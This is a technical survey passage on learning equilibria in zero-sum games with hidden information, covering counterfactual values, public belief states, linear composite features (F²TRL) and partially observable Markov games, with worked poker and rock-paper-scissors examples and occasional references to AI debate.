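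VMG can be run with any differentiable model, including a neural network, but the proof covers only the linear cases. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the exact minimum of an objective that itself contains the solutions of other optimisation problems. In matrix games, adding a penalty for deviating from a reference strategy gives these inner problems closed-form solutions, so ordinary gradient methods apply. An earlier method, MEX, required a separate model for each player, and its objective included the equilibrium value of every candidate model. VMG's objective needs only best-response values, which are easier to compute, but in a Markov game VMG still has to find an equilibrium of its current model before every round.

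These methods all assume that the game does not change after training. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, allow the transition probabilities to differ from those in training by up to a distance σ. Their backup uses the worst distribution over next states within that distance, and the learner has to estimate this distribution from ordinary training games. This would matter if, for example, a debater trained with a model of the judge and then faced the human judge.

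Their guarantees for general function classes depend on further conditions, including that the training games cover the situations that matter in the worst case. Their result for linear classes is more complete. When σ is 0, the shortfall grows as √K over K episodes, as in the earlier work, and they claim no better rate.

Their regret, unlike the exploiter algorithm's, also isn't enough to certify an equilibrium. It compares the equilibrium value with what player one earns against the policy the learner chose for player two. Suppose player one always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and player two always plays scissors. Player one earns 1 per game and the equilibrium value is 0, so the regret is −1 per game. But player two could win every game by switching to paper, and the pair's exploitability is 2.

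## Why hidden information breaks step-by-step value estimates

The algorithms for Markov games rely on a state having the same value under equilibrium play however the players reached it. A chess position, for example, is worth the same whatever moves led to it. The learner can therefore estimate the values at the last step, treat them as fixed, and use them to estimate the values one step earlier.

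The value of an information set isn't fixed, because it depends on how likely each of its positions is, which in turn depends on the opponent's strategy earlier in the game. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) calls this the backward dependence problem. *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Kalogiannis and Farina) describes its strategic side, which is that a player has to weigh using private information against keeping it secret. The best play with one hand therefore depends on what the player does with other hands. In Kuhn poker, for example, betting with the king earns more if the player sometimes bets with the jack too.

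### Rock-paper-scissors with double stakes

Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, give a small example. Player 1 secretly chooses rock, paper or scissors, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that move. The loser pays the winner 1 point, or 2 points if either player chose scissors. Player 1's payoffs are:

| Player 1's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
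|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Player 1's average payoff is p − 2s if player 2 replies with rock, 2s − r with paper, and 2r − 2p with scissors. The sum of these payoffs, weighted by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, is always zero, so at least one of them is negative unless all three are zero. They are all zero only for the mix (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is therefore player 1's equilibrium strategy. The game is symmetric, so player 2's equilibrium strategy is the same.

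Against that strategy, each of player 1's moves earns 0 on average. A learner working backwards would record a value of 0 for all three moves, so any mix of them would look optimal. But if player 1 plays the moves equally often, player 2 can reply with rock and win an average of 1/3 of a point per game, and if player 1 always plays scissors, player 2 can win 2 points per game. The recorded values are correct, but they leave out how the value of each move would change if player 1 made it more often, and more data would not fix this.

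The value of player 2's only information set depends on player 1's strategy, so no single number is correct for all strategies. If player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the value to player 2 is the largest of 2s − p, r − 2s and 2p − 2r. This is 0 at the equilibrium mix, 1/3 if player 1 mixes evenly and 1 if player 1 always plays rock.

In this game, one could avoid the problem by treating the two choices as simultaneous and solving the whole payoff matrix, as the Markov-game algorithms do at each state. In a longer game, the hidden information may matter for many moves, so the rows and columns would have to be complete plans for the rest of the game. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

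### Counterfactual values

Let Q(h, a) be a player's expected payoff after taking action a in position h, if both players follow their current strategies from then on. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, distinguish two ways of combining these payoffs over the positions h in an information set x:

- The action value is q(x, a) = Σ P(h | x) Q(h, a), the average payoff given that the player has reached x.
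- The counterfactual value is v(x, a) = Σ P₋(h) Q(h, a), where P₋(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to h.

With perfect recall, the player's own earlier moves are the same for every position in x, so the counterfactual value is the action value multiplied by P₋(x), the sum of P₋(h) over those positions.

In Kuhn poker, suppose player one has checked with the queen and player two has bet. Player two always bets with the king, and bets with the jack with probability β. Each of the two possible deals has probability 1/6. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so

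v(call) = (2β − 2)/6 and v(fold) = −(β + 1)/6.

Dividing by P₋(x) = (1 + β)/6 gives q(call) = −2(1 − β)/(1 + β) and q(fold) = −1. Calling is worth −2 if player two never bluffs and 0 if player two always bluffs. At the equilibrium value β = 1/3, calling and folding are both worth −1.

The weight matters when a learner combines results from episodes in which the opponent plays different strategies. Suppose player two always bluffs in half the episodes and never bluffs in the other half. The average action value of calling is −1, so calling looks no better than folding. But player one faces a bet twice as often in the episodes with bluffs, when calling is the better choice. The average counterfactual values are −1/6 for calling and −1/4 for folding, so player one should call.

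This is why CFR compares counterfactual values. If the regret in these values is small at every information set, the player's regret over the whole game is small too. Counterfactual values also stay defined where action values do not, as *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out. If player two never bets, the probabilities of the jack and the king after a bet are 0/0, but the counterfactual value is 0.

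### Noise in the regression targets

Under outcome feedback, the learner has to estimate counterfactual values from the games it plays. As in the tabular algorithms, it divides by μ(x), the probability that the player makes the moves leading to x. The regression target is

payoff / μ(x) if the episode passes through x, and 0 otherwise.

An episode passes through x with probability μ(x)P₋(x), so the average of this target is the counterfactual value of x. (To value a particular action, the learner also divides by the probability of choosing it.)

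If the player has already made six choices, each among ten equally likely actions, μ(x) is one in a million. If payoffs are 1 or −1 and chance and the opponent never prevent the player from reaching x, the target is a million or minus a million in one episode out of a million on average, and 0 in the rest. Its variance is about a million, so estimating its mean to within 0.1 takes about 10⁸ episodes.

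This does little harm when the estimates are stored in a table, because 100 ordinary visits to x would also take 10⁸ episodes. The large targets do more harm when information sets share parameters, because a single target of a million can shift the estimates at all of them. In the Markov-game regressions, by contrast, the targets never exceed the largest possible total reward.

In *ESCHER*, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022) measured this noise in neural versions of CFR. In phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, the estimates of an earlier method, DREAM, had a variance of about 5 × 10⁷, even though DREAM uses a learned value function to reduce it. The variance for their own method, ESCHER, was about 0.3. When ESCHER collects data for a player, it samples that player's moves from a fixed strategy and does not divide by their probability. Its estimates are therefore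 counterfactual regrets multiplied by a constant w(x), the fixed strategy's probability of leading to information set x. The constant does not change the strategy at x, because CFR chooses actions there in proportion to their positive regrets.

The comparison of variances somewhat overstates ESCHER's advantage, since the two methods estimate quantities on different scales. ESCHER's regret bound is also inversely proportional to the smallest w(x), so the factor of a million reappears there. Still, ESCHER beat DREAM in over 90% of their games of dark chess, in which players see only part of the board.

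Trying all of a player's own moves in every iteration also avoids the division. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the board game Stratego this would mean visiting more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per iteration, compared with at most 4,000 when following one game.

### Using the hidden history as the state

Much of ESCHER's advantage comes from a value function that takes the complete history as input, including both players' hidden information. If both strategies are fixed, the value of a history does not depend on how likely the players were to reach it. A learner that controls both players can record everything they see and use these values only in training, so each player's final strategy still depends only on what that player can observe.

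The learner cannot optimise separately at each history. In the rock-paper-scissors game, player 2 cannot see player 1's move, so player 2 has to use the same mix at all three positions. If player 2 could see the move, rock would be worth −1 to player 1, and paper and scissors −2 each. Using backward induction, player 1 would always play rock, and the game's value would be −1 instead of 0.

The shortcut can still work well in practice. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, also called dark chess. Obscuro keeps all the possible positions in memory and searches with an algorithm for hidden information. It then uses Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine that assumes full information, to evaluate the positions where its search ends. According to the paper, this works well because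 the game is similar to ordinary chess, though such evaluations do cause game-theoretic problems.

### Using the public belief as the state

Brown and colleagues expand the state into a public belief state, which includes probabilities for the hidden information. Suppose each of two players in a card game receives one of 52 cards but does not look at it. On their turn, players announce how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card. A referee who sees the card then picks an action with those probabilities. Both players can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card, and neither knows anything the other does not. The state consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card, and an action consists of 156 probabilities, three for each possible card.

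Backward induction works again with this state. In the rock-paper-scissors game, the belief after player 1's move is the mix itself, and its value to player 1 is

V(r, p, s) = min(p − 2s, 2s − r, 2r − 2p).

Maximising V over all mixes gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A search can find this mix by repeated adjustment. At the even mix, for example, player 2's best reply is rock. Against rock, player 1's rock, paper and scissors are worth 0, 1 and −2, so player 1 should shift from scissors towards paper. Brown and colleagues' program, ReBeL, works roughly this way. It trains a neural network to predict the value of every possible private hand at a given belief, and recalculates the beliefs and values as the search changes the strategies.

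The solution also has to work in the original game, where nobody announces a strategy. Sokota and colleagues show an important difference between the two versions, which Brown and colleagues call strategically identical. Once player 1 has announced (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), every reply is equally good, so the announced game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays paper. In the original game, an opponent who expects this wins 2 points every time by playing scissors. ReBeL avoids the problem by stopping its search at a random iteration, so its replies average to approximately an equilibrium strategy.

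Sokota and colleagues instead add a small reward for randomising, which makes the equilibrium unique. If the reward has size α and there are H moves with A actions each, exploitability is at most αH log A. For the rock-paper-scissors game with α = 0.01, this bound is about 0.02. With 600 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, α would have to be below about 0.000015 to guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.1.

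The main difficulty is the length of the belief. Even with every probability rounded to a multiple of 0.1, the 52-card game has about 10²² possible beliefs, so the learner needs function approximation. In Texas hold'em each player has 1,326 possible hands, so a belief has 2,652 entries. ReBeL handled beliefs of this size and beat a leading professional over 7,500 hands. In Stratego, however, there are more than 10³³ ways to arrange the hidden pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Their program, Ataraxos, uses a network that generates likely arrangements instead of listing all the probabilities. It defeated the most decorated Stratego player by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws, but this result has no accompanying bound on the number of games needed. If each debater had a private document of 100 tokens, an explicit belief would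 need about 10⁴⁷⁰ entries per debater.

Updating a belief also requires knowledge of the game. Garrido-Merchán (2026) makes this point in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* about a similar reduction for cooperative games. That reduction needs the transition and observation probabilities, so it suits planning in a known game, and using it for learning requires further assumptions.

*Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) makes one such assumption, that the belief given the public information does not depend on the players' strategies. This assumption excludes the rock-paper-scissors game, where the belief is player 1's strategy, and Kuhn poker, where the probability of a jack after a bet depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

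The assumption holds if chance alone determines what is hidden and each player acts only once. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies such games, which include simple auctions with private valuations. The learner can estimate the belief by counting how often each combination of private types occurs in recorded games. With rewards between −1 and 1, about 1/ε² recorded games are enough to reduce player 1's share of the exploitability to ε, ignoring factors for the size of the game and for how well the records cover the relevant moves. This is the same dependence on ε as in fully observed games.

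### Realizability when values depend on the opponent

For functions of the belief, realizability means that the class contains the function that maps each belief to its equilibrium value. Sokota and colleagues prove that this value changes continuously with the belief, which makes it easier to approximate. But in the rock-paper-scissors game, V is the minimum of three linear functions, with a kink at the equilibrium mix, so no linear function of the probabilities can represent it.

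ReBeL's guarantees do not show how many examples a network would need. The proof that its training converges assumes an idealised approximator that stores the latest value for each sampled belief, as a table would. In tests on a simplified version of hold'em, a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful, while one trained on beliefs from self-play did well. The network apparently needs to be accurate only on the beliefs that come up in play, a weaker requirement than realizability.

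If the functions take only an information set and an action as input, one equilibrium value function is no longer enough. For every pair of strategies μ and ν that may arise during learning, the class F must contain a function f with

f(x, a) = v^{μ,ν}(x, a) for every x and a,

where v^{μ,ν} is the counterfactual value when the player uses μ and the opponent uses ν. An opponent with Y information sets and B actions at each has Bʸ pure strategies. If each one requires its own function, log|F| is about Y log B, and the bound again grows with the number of information sets.

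Linear classes can avoid this because counterfactual values are linear in the probabilities that the opponent's moves lead to each point of the tree. In the Kuhn example, v(call) is −1/3 when β = 0, 0 when β = 1, and −1/6, halfway between them, when β = 1/2. So if a linear class can represent the values against each of the opponent's pure strategies, it can also represent them against every mixture. Action values are not linear in these probabilities. In the same example, q(call) is −2 when β = 0 and 0 when β = 1, but it is −2/3 when β = 1/2, not −1.

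Counterfactual values have a different drawback when there are many information sets. If chance deals the player one of a million equally likely cards and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, every counterfactual value after the deal is at most a millionth in absolute value. A function that is zero everywhere is then accurate to within a millionth but gives no information about how to play. An error bound on counterfactual values is therefore useful only if it is small relative to the probability of reaching each information set.

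## Linear features for games with hidden information

The rules that determine the reward for a position and two moves stay fixed, while the value of an information set changes with the opponent's strategy. Features can therefore describe the rewards, and the learner can work out the values from them. *Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach and proves a regret bound that depends on the number of features. Zhao, Chen and colleagues present their work as the first step in studying two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and linear function approximation. *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) had already tested a version of CFR with a linear representation in Leduc poker and the card game goofspiel.

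### Composite features

Zhao and colleagues write the game as a partially observable Markov game in which d features determine the reward:

r(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b)·θ.

As in other linear models, φ is a known function and θ is a list of d unknown numbers. A linear Markov game also needs linear transitions, which make d enormous when the state is the full history. A condition on the rewards alone avoids this problem.

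The players do not see the state s, so they cannot calculate φ(s, a, b) for the move they have just made. A small example has two hidden states and d = 2. A seller secretly supplies a sound machine with probability q and a faulty one otherwise. A test light shows green, amber or red, and the buyer, who sees only the light, buys or declines. Buying earns the buyer θ₁ if the machine is sound and θ₂ if it is faulty, at the seller's expense. Declining earns 0. Buying has features (1, 0) for a sound machine and (0, 1) for a faulty one, and declining has features (0, 0).

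Each colour is an information set containing both hidden states. To get around the hidden state, Zhao and colleagues construct a "composite" feature vector for each information set and action. The natural way to build one is to add up the features of the hidden states with the same weights that counterfactual values use:

Φ(x, a) = Σ P₋(s, b) φ(s, a, b).

The sum is over the states s in the information set x and the opponent's moves b. Here P₋(s, b) is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to s and the opponent then chooses b. With the same weights, the expected reward for choosing a at x is Φ(x, a)·θ, which is again linear.

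| Light | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Φ(light, buy) at q = 1/2 | Φ(light, buy) at q = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.6 | 0.1 | (0.30, 0.05) | (0.06, 0.09) |
| Amber | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0.15, 0.15) | (0.03, 0.27) |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.6 | (0.05, 0.30) | (0.01, 0.54) |

Suppose θ = (1, −1). Buying on green is then worth 0.25 at q = 1/2, but −0.03 at q = 1/10. A stored table value of 0.25 would be out of date as soon as the seller changed strategy. An estimate of θ stays correct, and the buyer only has to combine it with the new composite features. The advantage over a table grows with the number of information sets. If the light were a display with a million possible patterns, the buyer would have a million information sets but still only two unknown numbers.

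### Estimating the rewards

The buyer sees a light and a reward and has to estimate θ from them. Zhao and colleagues use a least-squares estimator based on the composite features. They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and call their estimator the fictitious least-squares loss estimator. The standard estimator for linear problems of this kind shows how such a method can work.

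Let z(x, a) be the average feature vector given that the player has reached x, which is Φ(x, a) divided by the probability P₋(x) that chance and the opponent lead there. For buying on green at q = 1/2, this is (0.30, 0.05)/0.35 = (6/7, 1/7). Let M be the average of the matrix zzᵀ over the information sets and actions that come up in play. After an episode with average features z and reward r, the estimate is

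θ̂ = r M⁻¹z.

The estimate is correct on average, because the expected reward is z·θ and the average of M⁻¹zzᵀθ is θ. If the buyer always buys and q = 1/2, the estimate is r·(3, −1) after green, r·(1, 1) after amber and r·(−1, 3) after red. With θ = (1, −1), green contributes 0.25·(3, −1) on average, amber contributes nothing, and red contributes −0.25·(−1, 3). These add up to (1, −1), which equals θ.

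Suppose the light is green, the buyer buys and the reward is 1. A tabular estimator would put the value of buying at 1 on green and 0 on amber and red. The least-squares estimator gives 0.85 on green, 0.30 on amber and −0.15 on red. The purchase on green also raises the estimate for amber, because it suggests that sound machines are profitable. It lowers the estimate for red because the estimator corrects for the faulty machines that also show green.

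This sharing reduces the noise. If every reward is 1 or −1, a natural measure of the estimator's variance is z·M⁻¹z, and its average over play is d. Here that average is 2, compared with 3 for a table with one entry per colour. With a million patterns, it would still be 2, while the table's would be a million. If every information set and action has its own feature, M⁻¹ divides by the probability of reaching that entry, and the method reduces to the tabular one.

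The player still has to explore. For example, a buyer who buys only on amber learns the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not θ₁ or θ₂ separately, and M then has no inverse.

### The update and the balanced transition

Zhao and colleagues combine their estimator with a standard method called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), and call the result F²TRL. Before each episode, FTRL picks the strategy that would have earned the most in all past episodes according to the estimates, minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. If μ(x, a) is the probability that the player's own moves lead to x and then choose a, the estimated total is linear in these numbers:

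Σ μ(x, a) G(x, a), where G(x, a) = Σ Φₜ(x, a)·θ̂ₜ over past episodes t.

Unlike in the tabular algorithm, a single episode changes the estimated reward of every action whose composite features overlap with those just seen.

The penalty needs a weight for each information set. With a million patterns, each pattern's total G(x, a) is tiny, since any one pattern appears so rarely. If the penalty had the same strength everywhere, the buyer would keep tossing a coin at every pattern. A common penalty, based on entropy, can carry a weight p(x) for each information set. In the buyer's game, the probability of each action at x is then proportional to

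exp(η G(x, a) / p(x)),

where η sets the speed of learning. Dividing by a p(x) of about one millionth brings the totals back to a useful scale.

The ideal weight would be P₋(x), the actual probability that chance and the opponent lead to x, but that changes whenever the opponent changes strategy. The learner can instead fix fictional probabilities for what happens after each of its moves and multiply them along the path to x to get p(x). For any strategy of the player, the products μ(x, a)p(x) sum to 1 at each step, so they form a probability distribution even if the real game has different probabilities. One balanced choice gives each branch a probability proportional to the number of information sets in it, so that no part of a large branch gets a negligible weight. Zhao and colleagues say that a "balanced transition" over information sets and actions is at the core of their analysis.

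The regret bound is worse when the fictional probabilities differ from the real ones. In the usual analysis of FTRL with an entropy penalty, the variance term is at most d times the largest ratio P₋(x)/p(x), and the regret bound grows with the square root of that term. If each of the million patterns has p(x) = 10⁻⁶ and chance produces them about equally often, the largest ratio is about 1. If the opponent could choose the pattern and always showed the same one, the largest ratio would be a million, and the regret bound would be 1,000 times larger.

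### The bound and the balance coefficient

Zhao and colleagues prove that when T is large, the regret of F²TRL over T episodes is at most about

λ√(dH²T),

up to logarithmic factors, where λ is what they call a balance coefficient. If both players use the algorithm with the same λ, the exploitability of their average strategies therefore falls to ε after about

4λ²dH²/ε²

episodes, provided that this number is already in the range where the bound holds. With 1,000 features, six steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.4 × 10⁷ λ². If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, rescaling so that the total lies between 0 and 1 cancels the factor H² and leaves 4λ²d/ε², or 400,000λ².

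The number of information sets does not appear in either expression, but λ may depend on it. If λ behaves like the square root of the ratio P₋(x)/p(x) above, it is at least 1, and the balanced choice of p keeps it below √X. If λ is close to √X, the regret would be proportional to √(Xd), compared with √(XA) in the tabular case, so a learner with more features than actions would do worse than one with a table.

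Limit hold'em illustrates the gap between these extremes. It has about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ information sets per player, so √X is about 13 million. With 1,000 features and the same reward scale, the bound for F²TRL is better than the tabular one if λ is below about 460,000, ignoring a further factor of H in the tabular bound. The linear method could therefore keep the better bound under considerable imbalance in this game, though not in the worst case.

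Logarithms are a smaller concern, since an entropy penalty over X information sets typically contributes only a factor of log X.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the regret, which is a constant times

√(d·min(d, H)·T).

For an average regret of ε, any algorithm therefore needs at least about d·min(d, H)/ε² episodes in some game with linear rewards. With the same 1,000 features, six steps and ε = 0.1, this is 600,000 episodes. For one player, the upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of λ²H when d is at least H, and by λ²H²/d when d is smaller. F²TRL is thus close to the best possible in a well-balanced game with few steps.

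### What the features leave out

Composite features contain the probabilities of chance events and of the opponent's moves, so a learner can calculate the features only if it knows both sets of probabilities. This is true even when rewards are linear. For example, in a variant of the combination lock from the tabular lower bound, the right combination leads to a "good" state with probability 1/2 + ε and otherwise to a "bad" state, while every other combination leads to each state with probability 1/2. The reward is always 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state.

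One feature describes these rewards exactly, but even a learner that knows θ has to try nearly all the combinations, about 1/ε² times each, because it does not know the transition probabilities. With ten actions at each of the first six steps and a seventh step to collect the reward, there are a million combinations, so the regret is at least on the order of 1,000√T. For the bound λ√(dH²T) to hold for a learner that doesn't know the transitions, λ would have to be at least about 140, ignoring constants and logarithms, and this minimum would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

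An opponent can create the same problem even if the learner knows all the chance probabilities. Suppose the opponent sees the combination and then decides whether the player gets 1 or 0. If the opponent gives 1 slightly more often after one secret combination, a game with a single feature becomes a combination lock. This case matters even though a real opponent has no reason to play this way, because regret compares the player with the best fixed strategy against whatever the opponent actually did. Self-play avoids the problem because one learner controls both players and knows both strategies.

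If the learner knows the transition probabilities as well as both strategies, the number of episodes need not depend on X or λ at all. Adding up the composite features along the game gives

V(μ, ν) = Φ(μ, ν)·θ,

where Φ(μ, ν) is the expected total of the d features when the players use μ and ν. The learner can calculate this vector without playing, so it faces an ordinary regression problem with d unknowns. A classical theorem on the design of experiments, due to Kiefer and Wolfowitz, shows that it can pick at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs of strategies whose results predict the value of every other pair. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, about d²H²/ε² episodes are enough to estimate all the values to within ε. The learner can then calculate an equilibrium of the estimated game without playing any more, and its exploitability is at most about 2ε.

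In our running case of 1,000 features and six steps, this simple method needs about 3.6 × 10⁹ episodes at ε = 0.1. The bound for F²TRL is lower if λ is below about 16, and higher otherwise. So hidden information does not by itself make the number of episodes grow with the number of information sets. But the simple method is impractical, because it has to choose from an exponential number of strategy pairs and then solve the whole game tree.

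### The strategy may still need a table

Linear rewards reduce what the learner has to estimate, but the strategy can remain as large as before. The buyer's game is a favourable case. For any pattern x, the estimated total reward for buying is

P(x | sound) Σ qₜ θ̂ₜ,₁ + P(x | faulty) Σ (1 − qₜ) θ̂ₜ,₂,

where qₜ is the probability of a sound machine in episode t. The two sums do not depend on x. The buyer can keep two running totals and calculate what to do when a pattern appears, even if there are a million patterns.

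This works because there are only two hidden states and the buyer makes only one decision. With more hidden states, the learner needs more running totals. With more decisions, the best action at x depends on the estimated rewards at all the information sets that can follow, so the learner has to work through that part of the tree before it can act. A general FTRL update over a tree takes time proportional to the number of information sets, unless the game has structure the learner can exploit. The features φ describe rewards and do not provide such structure.

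The average strategy is easier to handle with linear features than with neural networks. Before each game, the player can choose one of the T past strategies at random and follow it throughout, which has the same effect as playing the average. But the learner must store all T strategies or be able to reconstruct them.

For debate, linear rewards are about as plausible as the linear mixture model, since both require only that the judge's verdict be roughly linear in known features. But if each debater has a private document, a composite feature vector averages over all the documents the opponent might hold, weighted by how likely the opponent would have been to write its messages with each one. This sum could have 10⁴⁷⁰ terms, as an explicit belief could. Sampling might approximate the sum, but the debater would still have to search for a good message among a similar number of possible messages.

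### Experiments and later work

Zhao and colleagues tested F²TRL in several environments and report that the results support its effectiveness. The best test of the theory would be to enlarge the game tree while keeping d and λ fixed, because the bound predicts that the number of episodes needed would then barely change. Testing on a single small game would not be enough, since good performance could come from the features or from typical games being easier than the worst case.

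There appears to be no direct sequel. The lead author's dblp bibliography (*Canzhe Zhao*, updated in February 2026) lists no later paper on linear features in games with hidden information. The closest related work from the same group is *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). It also uses an artificial transition over information sets and actions, but it does so to make the current strategies converge instead of their averages, and it doesn't use features. The strategies' exploitability after k episodes shrinks as k^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the usual 1/√k rate.

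Other recent results are also stated in terms of the game tree. Kalogiannis and Farina prove that policy gradient methods, which adjust a strategy in the direction that improves its payoff, converge to an approximate equilibrium in zero-sum games with hidden information. These methods need a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε and the natural parameters of the game, not in a feature dimension. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* extends its method to extensive-form games by describing strategies with the path probabilities μ(x, a) above. It estimates losses by dividing by those probabilities, as a tabular learner does.

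## Models with a small hidden state

F²TRL estimates only the rewards. A learner can also estimate the other rules of the game, including the probabilities of chance events and of what each player sees, and calculate values from its estimates. This helps most when a long game depends on a small hidden state. Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty throughout a negotiation, and a light on it shows green, amber or red at every step. After 20 steps there are 3²⁰ possible sequences of colours, about 3.5 billion, but a model of the machine needs only a few probabilities.

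Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, proved the first bounds of this kind for a broad class of games. Their games have S hidden states and last H steps. At each step, the hidden state determines the probabilities of what the players observe, and the state and both players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1. In this section, A is the number of joint actions and O is the number of joint observations, which are combinations of what the two players see.

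### When observations reveal the state

A small number of hidden states is not enough to make a game easy to learn. A combination lock needs only two hidden states, "every choice so far was right" and "some choice was wrong". If the players see nothing until the last step, they still have to try nearly every combination.

Liu and colleagues exclude such games with a condition on the emission matrix. This matrix has one column for each hidden state, which lists the probabilities of the joint observations in that state. A game is α-weakly revealing if the smallest of the matrix's S singular values is at least α at every step. It follows that for any two mixtures ν₁ and ν₂ of hidden states,

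‖Eν₁ − Eν₂‖ ≥ α‖ν₁ − ν₂‖,

where E is the emission matrix and the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. Different mixtures of states must therefore produce noticeably different observations.

Suppose, as before, that the light shows green, amber and red with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 if the machine is sound, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 if it is faulty. The two pure states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. Their observation probabilities differ by (0.5, 0, −0.5), which has length 0.71. This is half the distance between the states, and no other direction gives a smaller ratio, so α = 0.5. If the light instead showed only green or red, with green having probability 0.51 for a sound machine and 0.49 for a faulty one, α would be only 0.02.

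The condition applies to the players' joint observations. Suppose two players each see one coin, and the hidden state is whether the coins match. In both states each player sees heads half the time, so neither can learn anything about the state from their own coin. Together, the coins identify the state with certainty, and α is about 0.71. A learner that controls both players can pool their observations during training, even though each player's final strategy uses only what that player sees.

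A weakly revealing combination lock is much easier to open. If a light turns green slightly more often while all the choices so far are right, the learner can find the right choice one step at a time instead of guessing the whole combination at once. This takes on the order of 1/α² tries for each option.

### Optimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OMLE-Equilibrium, keeps a set of models of the game. Each model specifies the starting, transition and observation probabilities. At first the set contains every α-weakly revealing model with S states, so the learner must know S and a lower bound on α. Each episode then has four steps:

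1. For every pair of deterministic strategies, the learner finds the highest total reward that any model in the set predicts for each player. This produces one payoff matrix for each player, with a row for every deterministic strategy of player one and a column for every one of player two.
2. It computes an equilibrium of this matrix game. The two optimistic payoffs need not sum to zero, so, as in OMNI-VI, a coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.
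3. The players play one episode with the resulting strategies, and the learner records what both of them saw and did.
4. For each model, the learner calculates the log-likelihood of all the records so far. It keeps the models that come within β of the best one.

After the last episode, the learner returns the strategies from a randomly chosen episode. The tolerance β is about H(S²A + SO), roughly the number of unknown probabilities, times a logarithm. Suppose a light is green half the time and a model gives green a 60% probability. Each observation lowers that model's log-likelihood relative to the truth by about 0.02 on average. With β = 100, the learner will discard the model after about 5,000 observations.

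With high probability the true model stays in the set, so the optimistic payoffs are at least as high as the true ones. If a player could gain a lot by deviating, some model in the set must therefore be too optimistic about the strategies in use. A player's payoff under two models can differ by at most H times the difference between their predictions of the episode's record, so such a model is also likely to predict the next record badly. The weakly revealing condition limits how often this can happen, much as a small eluder dimension does. For this part of the proof, the two players are equivalent to one player who sees both observations and chooses both actions. The argument could thus come directly from the single-player result of Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*

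For each episode, the regret counts the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating. After k episodes, the total is at most about

(S²AO/α²) √(k(S²A + SO)),

multiplied by an unspecified power of H and logarithms. An average gain of ε therefore takes about

S⁴A²O²(S²A + SO)/(α⁴ε²)

episodes, again multiplied by a power of H. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability is at most twice the average gain.

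Suppose only player one sees the three-coloured light and each player has two actions, so S = 2, A = 4 and O = 3. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 8 × 10⁷ episodes before multiplying by the power of H. With the fainter two-coloured light, it gives about 10¹³. Some polynomial dependence on 1/α is unavoidable even for a single player.

These numbers are large for such small games, and the advantage over a table appears only as the game gets longer. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two observations that needs at least 4^(H−1) information sets when written as a game tree, or about 2.7 × 10¹¹ for H = 20. The bound for OMLE-Equilibrium grows only as a power of H.

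### States that take several steps to identify

If there are more hidden states than joint observations, the emission matrix has more columns than rows and the condition fails. But several observations in a row may still identify the state. For example, suppose the state is a pair of binary digits and the players see only the first. If the second digit moves into first place at the next step, two observations in a row reveal both digits.

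Liu and colleagues extend the condition to m consecutive observations, together with the actions taken between them. The learner must now explore more actively by following its latest strategies up to some step and then choosing joint actions uniformly at random, repeating this for each possible switching point. The factor AO in the regret bound becomes A^(3m−2), so the number of episodes needed grows as A^(6m−4).

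With four joint actions, this factor is about 65,000 for m = 2 and 270 million for m = 3. If one player at a time chooses among 50,000 tokens, it is about 4 × 10³⁷ for m = 2. Exponential dependence on m is unavoidable in general, even with one player. But long windows are not always necessary. With four joint actions and four joint observations, three observations and the two actions between them can form 1,024 different records, which could in principle distinguish 1,000 hidden states.

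### When the learner cannot see what the opponent saw

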